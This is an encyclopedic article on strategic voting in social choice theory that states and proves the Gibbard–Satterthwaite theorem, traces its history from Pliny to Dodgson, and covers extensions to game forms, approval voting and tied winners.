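# Strategic voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

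## What manipulating a vote means, and how it was noticed before 1973

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. For example, someone who likes a small party best might vote for a larger one to keep out a third. Strategic voting is a central subject of social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The field's best-known result on the subject is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, named after the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, who published proofs in 1973 and 1975. The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, every such rule either lets one fixed voter always decide the winner or, in some situation, lets a voter get a better result by lying.

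Members of assemblies had complained about strategic voting for centuries, but they mostly blamed a particular procedure or their colleagues. It was only around 1960 that people began to suspect the problem affects nearly all voting.

### The basic terms

The options are the mutually exclusive things a group can choose, such as three candidates, a, b and c, for one post. A ranking lists the options from best to worst, so a voter who writes b, c, a likes b best and a least. A profile is a list of every voter's ranking. A voting rule is a function that assigns one winning option to every possible profile. It therefore needs a way to break ties, and in the examples below the tied option that comes first in the alphabet wins.

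Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, b, a. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Options a and b tie with two each, and the tie-break elects a. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot, so a gets 4 points, b gets 7 and c gets 4, and b wins. A third method compares the options two at a time. Three of the five voters prefer b to a, and four prefer b to c, so b beats both. An option that beats every other in this way is called the pairwise majority winner, or Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who proposed the test.

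Some profiles have no such winner. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

In the earlier plurality election among five voters, a won on the tie-break. The voter with the ranking c, b, a likes that result least. If this voter reports b, c, a instead, b gets a third first place and wins. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, described such manipulation as a voter's securing a preferred outcome by misrepresenting his preferences. Everyone else's ballot is held fixed, and the two outcomes are compared using the voter's true ranking. "Manipulation" implies no blame here, and Conitzer and Walsh (2016), in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it purely as a technical term for strategic misreporting.

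A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A single profile at which one voter gains is enough to fail this standard. *CSC304 L15*, a lecture by Shah, gives two rules that pass. The constant rule elects the same option whatever the ballots contain, and the dictatorial rule always elects one fixed voter's favourite among the options that can win. If the rule always follows voter 1, then voter 1 has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters. A voter is a dictator only if the rule follows them at every profile, not just in one election.

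### A lie that pays under the Borda count

Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. A majority puts a first, but b wins the Borda count if everyone votes honestly, because a's supporters all rank b second while b's supporters rank a last.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from three ballots a, b, c | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from two ballots b, c, a | 0 | 4 | 2 |
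| Honest total | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Total if one of the three reports a, c, b | 6 | 6 | 3 |

One of the first three voters can change this result by swapping b and c. The swap moves a point from b to c and leaves a's score unchanged, since a stays on top of the ballot. Now a and b tie at 6, and the alphabetical tie-break elects a, whom the voter sincerely prefers to b.

The two supporters of b have no effective reply. Their ballots already give b the maximum score and give a zero, and if they ranked c first instead, c would get at most 5 points. But the tactic can backfire if all three of a's supporters report a, c, b. The other two voters can then answer with c, b, a, so that c beats a by 7 points to 6 with the help of three people who all rank c last.

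The single lie also elects the option that beats each of the others three to two in pairwise votes. A manipulated result is not necessarily worse than an honest one, and in this case many people would say it is better.

### Why two options are safe

With two options and majority rule, nobody can gain by lying. A voter who prefers a to b can lie only by voting for b. If a wins when this voter is honest, the voter already has the better outcome. If b wins despite the honest vote, switching it to b while the other votes stay the same only adds to b's lead. The same reasoning covers a voter who prefers b.

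In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a short list of fairness conditions, as McLean (2019) recounts in *Voting*. These conditions include treating all voters alike and treating both options alike.

The argument fails with a third option because voters then have other ways to lie. With two options, a voter can lie only by supporting the one they like less. With three, they can keep their favourite on top but rank its main rival lower than they honestly would, as in the Borda example, or abandon a favourite with no chance of winning for an acceptable second choice, as in the plurality example.

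### From the Roman Senate to Oxford

A letter by Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, describes the second of those moves in a debate of around AD 105. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or had killed him on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen. Pliny proposed to release them after interrogation, another senator to banish them to an island, and a third to execute them. The supporters of death and of banishment sat together, planning to defeat release first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny demanded that the Senate count the three parties separately, which suited him because his own was the largest, and he got his way. The senator who had proposed death then dropped his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him. The online collection Roman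 Letters has the text in Latin and English.

Pliny gives no figures, but suppose 40 senators favoured release, 35 banishment and 25 death. Release wins a three-way count. If the 25 move to banishment, banishment wins by 60 to 40. By the definition above, the leader of the death party manipulated the vote, because he gave up his first choice to block release, his last choice. Pliny did not, because he voted for what he wanted and argued about the counting rule.

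Pliny never names the proposal that won, and scholars disagree about which it was. Whitton, in *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, credits him with securing acquittal. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, says that banishment won. He adds that it was probably the pairwise majority winner too, on the reasonable assumption that the harshest senators preferred banishment to release and the mildest preferred banishment to death. The letter fits McLean's account better, because Pliny had complained that the two harsher parties would outvote his if they joined forces, and they eventually did.

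Some later reformers tried to prevent such manoeuvres. In the conclave that Pope Gregory X introduced in 1274, McLean writes, the cardinals were locked in one room on shrinking rations and forbidden to make pacts or side payments. In 1434 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed what is in effect the Borda count, with secret ballots, for the mutually suspicious princes who elected the Holy Roman emperor.

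The count is named after the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. His *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin* attacked plurality voting by disputing the general belief that the candidate with the most votes is always the one the electors want. In the mid-1790s the Academy's successor adopted his method for electing its own members, who soon found its weakness. The historian and statesman Pierre Daunou, who reviewed the system in 1801, reported that voters put the most dangerous rivals of their favourites at the bottom of their lists, as the voter who reported a, c, b did in the example above.

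Borda reportedly answered that he intended his scheme only for honest men. Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, takes the wording of this famous remark from a 1919 book, published 120 years after Borda's death. But McLean reports that Daunou, who belonged to the same institution as Borda, confirmed the remark, so the substance is probably right even if the exact words are not. Balinski, a later voting theorist, notes that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had found his own route to the Borda count, rejected it because voters could so plainly manipulate it.

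Condorcet had identified the cause by 1788. In his example 81 voters choose among Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and beats Jack easily, but the Borda count gives Paul 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33. Paul wins because of how both men compare with Jack, which Condorcet thought irrelevant to the choice between Peter and Paul. The lie in the five-voter example works for the same reason. One voter swaps b and c, and the winner changes from b to a even though nobody changes their ranking of a relative to b.

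Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, came to the problem through college business and knew none of this French work. In a pamphlet of 1873 he considered letting each elector divide a fixed number of marks among the candidates. He argued that each elector would realise the others might give all their marks to one favourite and would feel obliged to do the same, so the method would reduce to plurality voting. He then recommended the Borda count, which has a similar weakness. When his college tried it, Becker received 48 points and Baynes 47, but Baynes won a direct vote between the two and the college elected him. By the following year, in *Suggestions As to the Best Method of Taking Votes*, Dodgson no longer advised starting with points. McLean attributes the change to Dodgson's discovery that his colleagues could manipulate the count.

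Dodgson's *A Method of Taking Votes* (1876) shows that pairwise voting can also be manipulated, because a few insincere votes can produce a circle of majorities where honest voting would produce a clear winner. Suppose there are nine electors, A, B and C have three supporters each, and honest votes would give A a 5–4 win over each of the others. One supporter of B, who prefers A to C, votes for C anyway, and C beats A 5–4. A's supporters now have a reason to stop C from beating B as well, so one of them, who prefers C to B, votes for B, and B beats C 5–4. Each candidate has now beaten one rival and lost to the other. Dodgson's advice to electors who want to vote this way is to vote against the more popular of any two candidates they do not want. This is risky. If A's supporters had voted honestly in the last round, C would have beaten both rivals, and the B supporter who first voted insincerely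 would have ended up with their last choice instead of their second.

Dodgson complained that votes of this kind make an election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of what the electors want. He thought it impossible to prevent them, but he proposed a preliminary vote on signed papers, reasoning that electors who do not know how the others are voting have less reason to vote against their real opinion. When there were only two issues, he saw no need for this and thought open voting was the obvious course.

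### Vickrey, Dummett and Farquharson

The modern theory began with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible ranking for the whole group. Arrow mentioned strategic voting but did not analyse it, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) point out in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*. The economist William Vickrey went further, giving the misrepresentation of preferences its own section in *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960). His claim there, which Vlek (2009) summarises in *Allan Gibbard*, concerns two of Arrow's conditions. Independence requires that the group's order of any two options depend only on how the voters order those two, a condition Condorcet found the Borda count fails. Positive association requires that an option which rises on some ballots and falls on none must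 not fall in the group's ranking.

Vickrey claimed that a rule satisfying both independence and positive association is safe from manipulation. The reasoning is the same as in the two-option case. Suppose the group ranks y first and some voter prefers x. By independence, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. This voter's honest ballot already puts x above y, so the only lie that could affect the comparison is to put y above x, and by positive association that cannot help x.

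Vickrey also conjectured the converse, that any rule safe from manipulation must have both properties. Arrow had shown that when there are three or more options and voters may hold any ranking, the only rules with both properties are dictatorships and rules that ignore the voters on some pair of options. If Vickrey was right, every rule safe from manipulation would also be one of these two kinds.

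A year later the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson made the general claim. Farquharson later brought Pliny's letter to the attention of voting theorists and used it as his running example. Their 1961 paper, "Stability in Voting", is mostly about when majority voting has a stable outcome, but it remarks in passing that we cannot assume everyone votes sincerely, since "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" under which a strategic vote never helps the voter. Salles quotes the remark in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a strategic vote never helps under majority rule on two options or under dictatorship. The claim needed to allow for those exceptions, and it needed a proof, which Gibbard supplied twelve years later.

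## The theorem of 1973–1975 and its proof

Gibbard published his proof in July 1973. Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. He received his doctorate from Wisconsin that year, according to Eichinger's *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (2009), and circulated a discussion paper, *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure*. His journal article followed in 1975.

### What the theorem states

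The theorem concerns a finite group of voters and a voting rule that meets four premises:

- The rule elects exactly one option at every profile.
- Chance plays no part, so the same ballots always give the same winner.
- Voters may hold and report any strict ranking, meaning any order of the options without ties.
- At least three options can win. That is, for each of them there is some profile at which it wins.

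Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial.

The previous section showed the "if" half, that a dictatorial rule gives nobody a reason to lie. The "only if" half is more surprising, and a small case shows how strong it is. Two voters who rank three options can produce 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A voting rule assigns one of three winners to each profile, so there are 3<sup>36</sup> possible rules, about 150 quadrillion. Exactly two of the rules under which all three options can win are strategyproof. One always elects voter 1's favourite, and the other always elects voter 2's.

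### Monotonicity

The proof below follows Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which adapts a device that the economist John Geanakoplos used to simplify the proof of Arrow's theorem. We change a profile one ballot at a time to find the voter whose new ballot changes the winner. We assume throughout that the rule is strategyproof, and the goal is to find a dictator.

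The proof need only cover rules under which every option can win. Suppose a voter changes their ballot but keeps the options that can win in the same order, and the winner changes from x to y. Both ballots rank x and y in the same order, so a voter whose true ranking is one of these ballots would gain by submitting the other. This cannot happen under a strategyproof rule, so options that can never win have no effect on the result, and one can delete them from the ballots.

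Suppose x wins at some profile, and voters then change their ballots but still rank x above every option they ranked it above before. Monotonicity is the property that x must still win.

To prove it, suppose the voters replace their old ballots with the new ones one at a time, and the winner changes from x to another option y when one voter switches. If that voter's old ballot ranks y above x, someone who truly holds the old ranking gains by reporting the new one. If the old ballot ranks x above y, the new one does too, because no option that was below x has moved above it. Someone who truly holds the new ranking then gets y by voting honestly but could get x, which they prefer, by reporting the old ballot. Both cases contradict strategyproofness, so the winner never changes.

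This condition is stronger than it may sound, because the other options can change places among themselves. The Borda count fails it in the five-voter example from the previous section. When one of a's supporters reported a, c, b, option a won on the tie-break. If that voter goes back to the honest ranking a, b, c, then b wins, even though a is still first on the ballot and has not fallen behind any other option.

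### Unanimity

If all voters rank an option x first, x must win. By assumption, x wins at some profile. Suppose every voter replaces their ballot there with one that has x at the top. No option that was below x on a ballot moves above it, so by monotonicity x still wins. The new ballots can rank the other options in any order, so this covers every profile where all voters rank x first.

The rest of the proof needs two consequences.

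An option y can't win if every voter ranks the same option x above it. Suppose y did win, and let every voter move x to the top of their ballot. Since x was already above y on every ballot, y doesn't fall behind any option it was ahead of, so it should still win. But everyone now ranks x first, so x must win.

Monotonicity also implies that if a is winning and some voters swap a with b, which is next to it on their ballots, the winner afterwards is a or b. Any other option d has the same options above and below it before and after the swap, so if d won afterwards, monotonicity would make it the winner beforehand too.

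### The voter who turns the result

Let a and b be any two options, and suppose every voter initially ranks a first and b last. By unanimity, a wins. Voter 1 then raises b one place at a time. Option a keeps winning until b passes it, because until then no option has moved ahead of a. When b passes a, the two swap places, so the winner is either a or b. Voter 2 then raises b in the same way, followed by voter 3, and so on.

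When the last voter has finished, everyone ranks b first and b wins. So some voter, the pivot, must be the first whose swap of a and b changes the winner from a to b. Profiles 1 and 2 in the table are those just before and just after the pivot's swap. The dots stand for the remaining options, in any fixed order.

| Profile | Each voter before the pivot | The pivot | Each voter after the pivot | Winner |
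|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, … | a, b, … | a, …, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, … | b, a, … | a, …, b | b |
| 3 | b, …, a | b, a, … | …, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, …, a | a, b, … | …, a, b | a |
| 5 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, a, b | a |
| 6 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, b, a | a |

### Bringing in a third option

The remaining rows make a less and less popular with everyone except the pivot, and a wins anyway.

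Profile 3 is the same as profile 2 except that the other voters have moved a down, either to last place or to just above b. No voter has moved an option from below b to above it, so b still wins.

In profile 4 the pivot swaps a and b back. The winner must be a or b. Suppose b won. Between profile 4 and profile 1, no voter moves an alternative from below b to above it, because b stays first for the voters before the pivot and second for the pivot, and it is already last for everyone else. So b would also win at profile 1, but a wins there. Hence a wins at profile 4.

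Profile 5 introduces the third option, c. The voters rearrange their ballots so that c is above b on every one. Option a is still first for the pivot, last for the voters before the pivot, and above only b for the voters after. Since a has not fallen behind any option, a wins.

In profile 6 the voters after the pivot swap a and b, so either a or b wins. Every voter ranks c above b, so b can't win. Therefore a wins.

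Alternative a wins at profile 6, where the pivot ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. In any other profile where the pivot ranks a first, no alternative has moved from below a to above it on any ballot, because the pivot still ranks a first and the other voters had nothing below it. So a wins whenever the pivot ranks it first.

### One voter for every option

The argument for a works for every option, so for each option there is some voter who gets it elected whenever they rank it first. If different voters had this power for two options x and y, both options would have to win when the first voter ranked x first and the second ranked y first. But the rule elects only one option, so the same voter has this power for every option and is therefore a dictator.

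Applying the argument to a rule without a dictator leads to a case where a voter gains by lying. Take plurality with five voters, three options and the alphabetical tie-break. The pivot is the third voter, since b needs three first places to beat a. Profile 4 then has two voters who rank the options b, c, a, one who ranks them a, b, c, and two who rank them c, a, b. If plurality were strategyproof, a would win here. But b and c tie with two first places each, and b wins the tie-break. If one of the last two voters reports a, c, b instead, a and b tie and a wins the tie-break. This voter prefers a to b.

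### Where the premises are needed

The proof of monotonicity uses a voter's ranking to compare two outcomes, which works only if each outcome is a single option. If a voter ranks a first, c second and b third, the ranking does not settle whether they would prefer c to a tie between a and b, or to a coin toss between them. Allowing chance changes the result, because a rule that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie and has no dictator.

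The proof also relies on every strict ranking being possible. Monotonicity depends on each ballot being a possible true ranking for the voter who casts it, and the table uses profiles that a real electorate might never produce, such as profile 6, where all voters but one rank a last.

The conclusion can fail if some profiles can't occur. Campbell and Kelly's *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) gives an example with three options x, y and z and an odd number of voters. It allows only profiles in which either everyone ranks z first or voters disagree about every pair of options. The rule elects z if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise elects whichever of x and y a majority prefers. All three options can win and nobody is a dictator, but no voter can gain by lying. If x or y wins, at least one voter ranks the winner above z, so a voter who prefers z to the winner can't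 make the vote for z unanimous by lying. Lying about x and y doesn't help either, as in any majority vote on two options.

Campbell and Kelly's main theorem is that dictatorship returns if one removes the profiles where everyone ranks z first. When there are three or more voters and they disagree about every pair of options, any strategyproof rule under which at least three options can win is dictatorial. The smaller domain gives a stronger impossibility because the majority rule in their example can elect z only at the removed profiles, and without them only two options can win. They also observe that every earlier proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem relies on profiles where all voters prefer one option to another. The proof above also uses such profiles, in its unanimity step and in profiles 5 and 6, where everyone ranks c above b.

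With only two options, the proof works until the step that needs a third option, c. Under majority rule with three voters, for example, the pivot is voter 2. When voter 3 swaps a and b in the last step, only voter 2 still supports a, and b wins by two votes to one. A third option that everybody preferred to b would have prevented this.

The number of voters must be finite, because the argument changes ballots one at a time until it reaches the last one. The computer scientist Tobias Nipkow, whose machine-checked proof appears below, found that he could drop the assumption that the number of options is finite.

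### The two exceptions

Both ways out of the theorem exist, and neither is much use for an election.

The first is to let only two options win. Suppose ten options are on the ballot, and the rule ignores eight of them and elects whichever of a and b more voters rank higher, with ties going to a. A ballot then affects the result only through its order of a and b, so a voter gains nothing by lying, just as in any majority vote on two options. The rule would still be strategyproof if b needed the support of two thirds of the voters to beat a. However, an option that everybody ranks first may have no chance of winning.

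The choice of the two options must also not depend on the ballots. In a two-round election, the leading candidates in the first round advance to the second, so the ballots determine the finalists. Any of more than two candidates could win, so the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

The other exception is dictatorship, which is defined only over the options that can win. If the rule never elects d, a dictator who likes d best gets their favourite among the options that can win. A definition that required the dictator's overall favourite to win would miss this case, and the theorem would be false as stated.

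### A theorem about honest voters

After the unanimity step, the proof uses only monotonicity and unanimity. That part therefore proves a separate theorem, which Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite published in 1977. With at least three options and an unrestricted domain, a rule is monotonic and unanimous if and only if it is dictatorial. Baryshnikov and Root (2023), in *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, prove this version first and derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from it.

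Klaus and Bochet (2013), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, describe the 1977 theorem as establishing that the two properties are equivalent. The proof above showed that strategyproofness implies monotonicity. To prove the converse, suppose a monotonic rule elects x when a voter is honest and y when the same voter lies, and the voter prefers y to x. Let this voter instead submit a ballot with y first and x second, while the other ballots stay the same. No candidate has overtaken y relative to the dishonest ballot, so y wins by monotonicity. Relative to the honest ballot, x hasn't been overtaken either, because y was already above it, so x also wins. Since x and y can't both win, no such profitable lie exists.

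This argument works only if the domain includes the ballot with y first and x second, and a restricted domain may not. Klaus and Bochet look for conditions on the domain under which the link holds.

The equivalence of strategy-proofness and monotonicity shows that strategic voting is not only a problem of dishonest voters. Even if all voters were honest, as Borda assumed, any rule that has no dictator and lets at least three options win would have two profiles such that some option x wins at the first and loses at the second, although x has not fallen behind any option in any voter's ranking. Whether this is a serious fault is open to argument. Monotonicity requires x to keep winning however voters reorder the other options, as long as x falls behind none of them, and one may feel that such changes should sometimes matter.

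### Gibbard's route and Satterthwaite's

Gibbard obtained the result for voting from a more general theorem about procedures with any kind of ballot. His proof turns the voting rule into a procedure that ranks all the options and then applies Arrow's theorem. In the version he used, if a procedure turns every profile into a group ranking of at least three options, follows unanimous preferences and satisfies independence, then there is a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

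The construction, as Vlek presents it, compares options two at a time. To decide whether the group ranks x above y, it moves x and y to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and lists the other options below them in the same fixed order on every ballot. If the voting rule then picks x, the group ranks x above y.

Independence holds because the altered ballots contain only each voter's ordering of x and y. Unanimity also holds, since if everyone prefers x to y, x is first on every altered ballot and wins.

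The harder step is showing that the group's comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose the group ranks x above y and y above z. Move all three to the top of every ballot, again keeping each voter's order. One of the three must win, since everyone ranks every other option below x. If y won, dropping z back to its fixed place would not make y fall behind anything, so y would still win and would therefore beat x in their pairwise test, contradicting the group's ranking of x above y. If z won, dropping x back would likewise make z beat y, contradicting the ranking of y above z. So x wins, and dropping y back shows that the group ranks x above z.

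Arrow's theorem gives a dictator over the group ranking, and it remains to check that this person also controls the original rule. Let w win at some profile, and let v be any other option. Moving v and w to the top of every ballot, in their existing order, does not put w below any option it was above, so w still wins and the group ranks w above v. The dictator must therefore rank w above v too. This holds for every v, so w is the dictator's favourite.

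Gibbard's construction also settles most of Vickrey's conjecture that any rule safe from manipulation must satisfy independence and positive association. Satterthwaite settled the rest in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975). He proved the impossibility directly, by induction, and then showed that strategyproof voting rules and group-ranking procedures that meet Arrow's conditions correspond to one another, with exactly one ranking procedure for each rule. Vlek notes that Gibbard had not proved this uniqueness, nor that the group ranking satisfies positive association, but that both gaps are easy to fill. Satterthwaite then used the correspondence to give a new proof of Arrow's theorem from the voting theorem, reversing the direction of Gibbard's derivation.

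### Shorter proofs and machine-checked ones

Many economists have since looked for shorter proofs. Salvador Barberà published direct ones in the early 1980s, based on pivotal voters. Around 2000, Geanakoplos's simpler proof of Arrow's theorem led to more. Jean-Pierre Benoît adapted it to strategic voting in 2000, and a year later Reny proved Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem side by side, using almost the same steps.

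The economist Arunava Sen's 2001 proof, which Demuynck (2026) teaches in *Lecture 2*, works by induction on the number of voters. It treats two voters who always submit the same ballot as one voter, which produces a strategyproof rule for a group with one fewer voter. By the induction hypothesis, that rule has a dictator. If the dictator is not the merged pair, the same person dictates in the original group. If it is the merged pair, one still has to show that one of the two decides alone when they disagree.

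Another approach repeatedly shrinks a decisive group, one that can elect any option if all its members rank it first. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the step ends with one decisive voter. To split a group, he takes a profile where one member and everyone outside the group rank a first and b last, while the other members rank b first and a last. Either a or b must win. If b wins, the other members are decisive on their own. If a wins, a longer argument shows that the single member is decisive. Endriss (2013), in *Impossibility Theorems*, uses the same technique for the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem.

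Baryshnikov and Root use topology to prove the theorem. They turn the set of profiles and the set of options into geometric spaces, and show that a monotonic and unanimous rule gives a continuous map from the first to the second. With n options, the space of options has the shape of a sphere of dimension n − 2. In that dimension, the space of profiles has the same kind of holes as a product of such spheres, one for each voter. The map has to project onto one voter's sphere, and that voter is the dictator.

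Because so many proofs work for both Arrow's theorem and this one, people have looked for a common source. Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, derives both theorems and two other impossibility results from a single theorem. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, find a principle that underlies both. Some authors go further and call the two theorems equivalent, meaning that each follows easily from the other. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* gives a practical measure of how easy this is. He wrote the proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every inference, and his derivation of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's was only 20% shorter than his proofs of Arrow's theorem from scratch.

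Nipkow also found gaps in published arguments. One of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem left out some cases, and the version he published in 2005 still missed one. A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan had a similar omission. Nisan also called the final step of Gibbard's route, from a dictator over the ranking to a dictator over the rule, "obvious", but Nipkow could find no way to do it without monotonicity. All of these gaps were repairable, and none affected the truth of either theorem.

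*Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) contains the complete proof files in their April 2026 version. In June 2026 a second verified proof became available in Lean, a similar proof checker. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas from economics and computer science, including Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Bei, Ma and colleagues built the library with the help of AI tools, which they found very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing them after a definition changed.

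The tools were less reliable at writing definitions that captured the intended concept, and Bei and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether a definition does so. The checker guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so a reader still has to confirm that the definitions are the right ones. That is easy for this theorem, because Nipkow uses only one line each to define manipulation, a dictator and the condition that every option can win.

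## Other ballots, ties and kinds of output

The proof in the previous section assumes that voters submit rankings and that the rule returns one winner. In many procedures, voters instead score the options or vote in several rounds. A count may also end in a tie, and a hiring committee may want a full ranking of the applicants. The impossibility still holds in full with other kinds of ballot. When the rule can return ties or rankings, whether it holds depends on how voters compare the results.

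### Any procedure in which people act

Gibbard's 1973 result follows from his more general theorem about what he called game forms. In a game form, each person chooses a strategy, and a function assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies, without chance. A strategy can be a complete plan for every stage of a procedure, so the definition covers run-offs, bargaining and debate in the Roman Senate as well as ballots.

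A game form does not mark any strategy as the honest one, as Vlek points out, so one cannot ask whether voters gain by lying. Gibbard asked instead whether voters always have a dominant strategy, one that gives them at least as good an outcome as any other strategy, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if every voter has a dominant strategy for any preferences they might hold. A dictator is someone who can force any possible outcome by choosing the right strategy. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

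The converse fails. Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain, and the others hold a Borda count if voter 1 abstains. Voter 1 is a dictator because they can force any outcome, but the others' best votes can still depend on how they expect each other to vote.

The proof turns the game form into a voting rule. For each voter i and each ranking P, pick a dominant strategy σ<sub>i</sub>(P), and define

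v(P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>n</sub>) = g(σ<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>1</sub>), …, σ<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>n</sub>)).

Suppose voters give their rankings to agents, who play the procedure for them using the strategy that is dominant for the ranking they receive. A false ranking would only make the agent play a different strategy, and no strategy does better for the voter than the one that is dominant for the true ranking. So v is strategyproof.

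Gibbard then applied his Arrow construction to v, but the voting theorem allows a shorter proof. Suppose some combination of strategies produces x in the original procedure, g. We can replace these strategies one at a time with those the agents would play for voters who rank x first. Each new strategy is dominant for such a voter, and the old strategy would have produced x, so the new one must produce x too. Every outcome of g can therefore win under v. Since g has at least three outcomes, v has a dictator, k.

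In the original procedure, however, the others may play strategies that no agent would choose. Suppose k plays the agent's strategy for a ranking with x first, and the outcome is some other option y. If we replace the others' strategies one at a time with those the agents would play for voters who rank y first, the outcome stays y by the same reasoning. But then v elects y although k ranks x first, which is impossible. So k can force any outcome in g as well.

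### Scores and approvals

Approval voting lets each voter approve any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose three voters use it to choose among a, b and c, with ties broken alphabetically, and voter 1 ranks them a, b, c. If one of the others approves only b and the other approves a and b, voter 1 can elect a by approving a but not b, whereas approving both would elect b. If instead one of the others approves only c and the other approves b and c, a cannot win, and voter 1 must approve b to prevent c from winning.

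Scoring the options from 0 to 10 does not help. If the other two voters give 10 points to each option they approved and 0 to the rest, voter 1 has to give b 0 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

Voter 1 does not have to lie in any obvious sense, because approving a alone and approving both a and b each fit the ranking a, b, c. But which ballot is better depends on how the others vote, and Gibbard's theorem shows that the same problem arises in every procedure that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator. Approval voting avoids the problem when each voter only sorts the options into good and bad, but the theorem lets voters hold any ranking.

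### Tied winners

So far, an alphabetical tie-break has guaranteed a single winner. It is arbitrary, but some such device is unavoidable because if two voters disagree about two options, no rule that treats both voters alike and both options alike can choose between them. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, add that voters often cannot predict how a tie will be broken. For example, the House of Representatives settled the US presidential election of 1824, and its choice surprised some voters more than others. A voter who could manipulate such an election might not know it.

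A rule may return a set of winners and leave the final choice to some other method. A voter's ranking of single options does not determine how they compare such sets, so any definition of manipulation for such a rule needs a further assumption.

Duggan and Schwartz count a misreport as a gain if the new set contains an option the voter prefers to everything in the old set, or if the old set contains an option the voter likes less than everything in the new one. An optimist, who judges a set by its best member, would welcome the first change, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst, would welcome the second. Duggan and Schwartz justify their definition without assuming either attitude. If the new set contains an option y that is better than everything in the old set, and y has any chance of winning the tie-break, then some voter with this ranking values y highly enough to gain from the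 change.

Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives a version of the Duggan–Schwartz theorem taken from the mathematician Alan Taylor. It concerns rules for three or more options under which each option is the sole winner at some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. Endriss calls this voter a weak dictator.

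Duggan and Schwartz's original theorem requires only that each option be among the winners at some profile, but there must be a single winner when all voters submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and the last swaps the top two. Under these conditions, the only rule that cannot be manipulated is a full dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins alone. Requiring a single winner in the second case is necessary, because a rule that returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2 meets all the other conditions.

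This test arguably finds gains too easily. For example, one rule elects the pairwise majority winner if there is one and otherwise returns every option. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, there is no pairwise majority winner, so all three options win. If the first voter reports bac instead, b beats both rivals and wins alone. A pessimist counts this as a gain because c is ruled out, but the voter has also lost any chance of a.

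Two stricter definitions of a gain exclude this case. In 1977 the economist Jerry Kelly proposed that a voter prefers a new set only if every option in it is at least as good as every option in the old one, and at least one is better than some option in the old one. The voter then does at least as well however the ties are broken. In 1979 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors studied a comparison that he credited to Peter Fishburn. It requires every option that joins the set to be better than everything in the old set, and every option that leaves to be worse than everything in the new one. This suits a voter who thinks a chairperson with a fixed but unknown ranking will choose among the winners. The table applies the tests to a voter who ranks a, b, c.

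| Old winners | New winners | Gain for an optimist or a pessimist | Gain under Fishburn's comparison | Gain under Kelly's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | a | yes | yes | yes |
| a, b, c | a, b | yes | yes | no |
| a, b, c | b | yes | no | no |
| b | a, c | yes | no | no |

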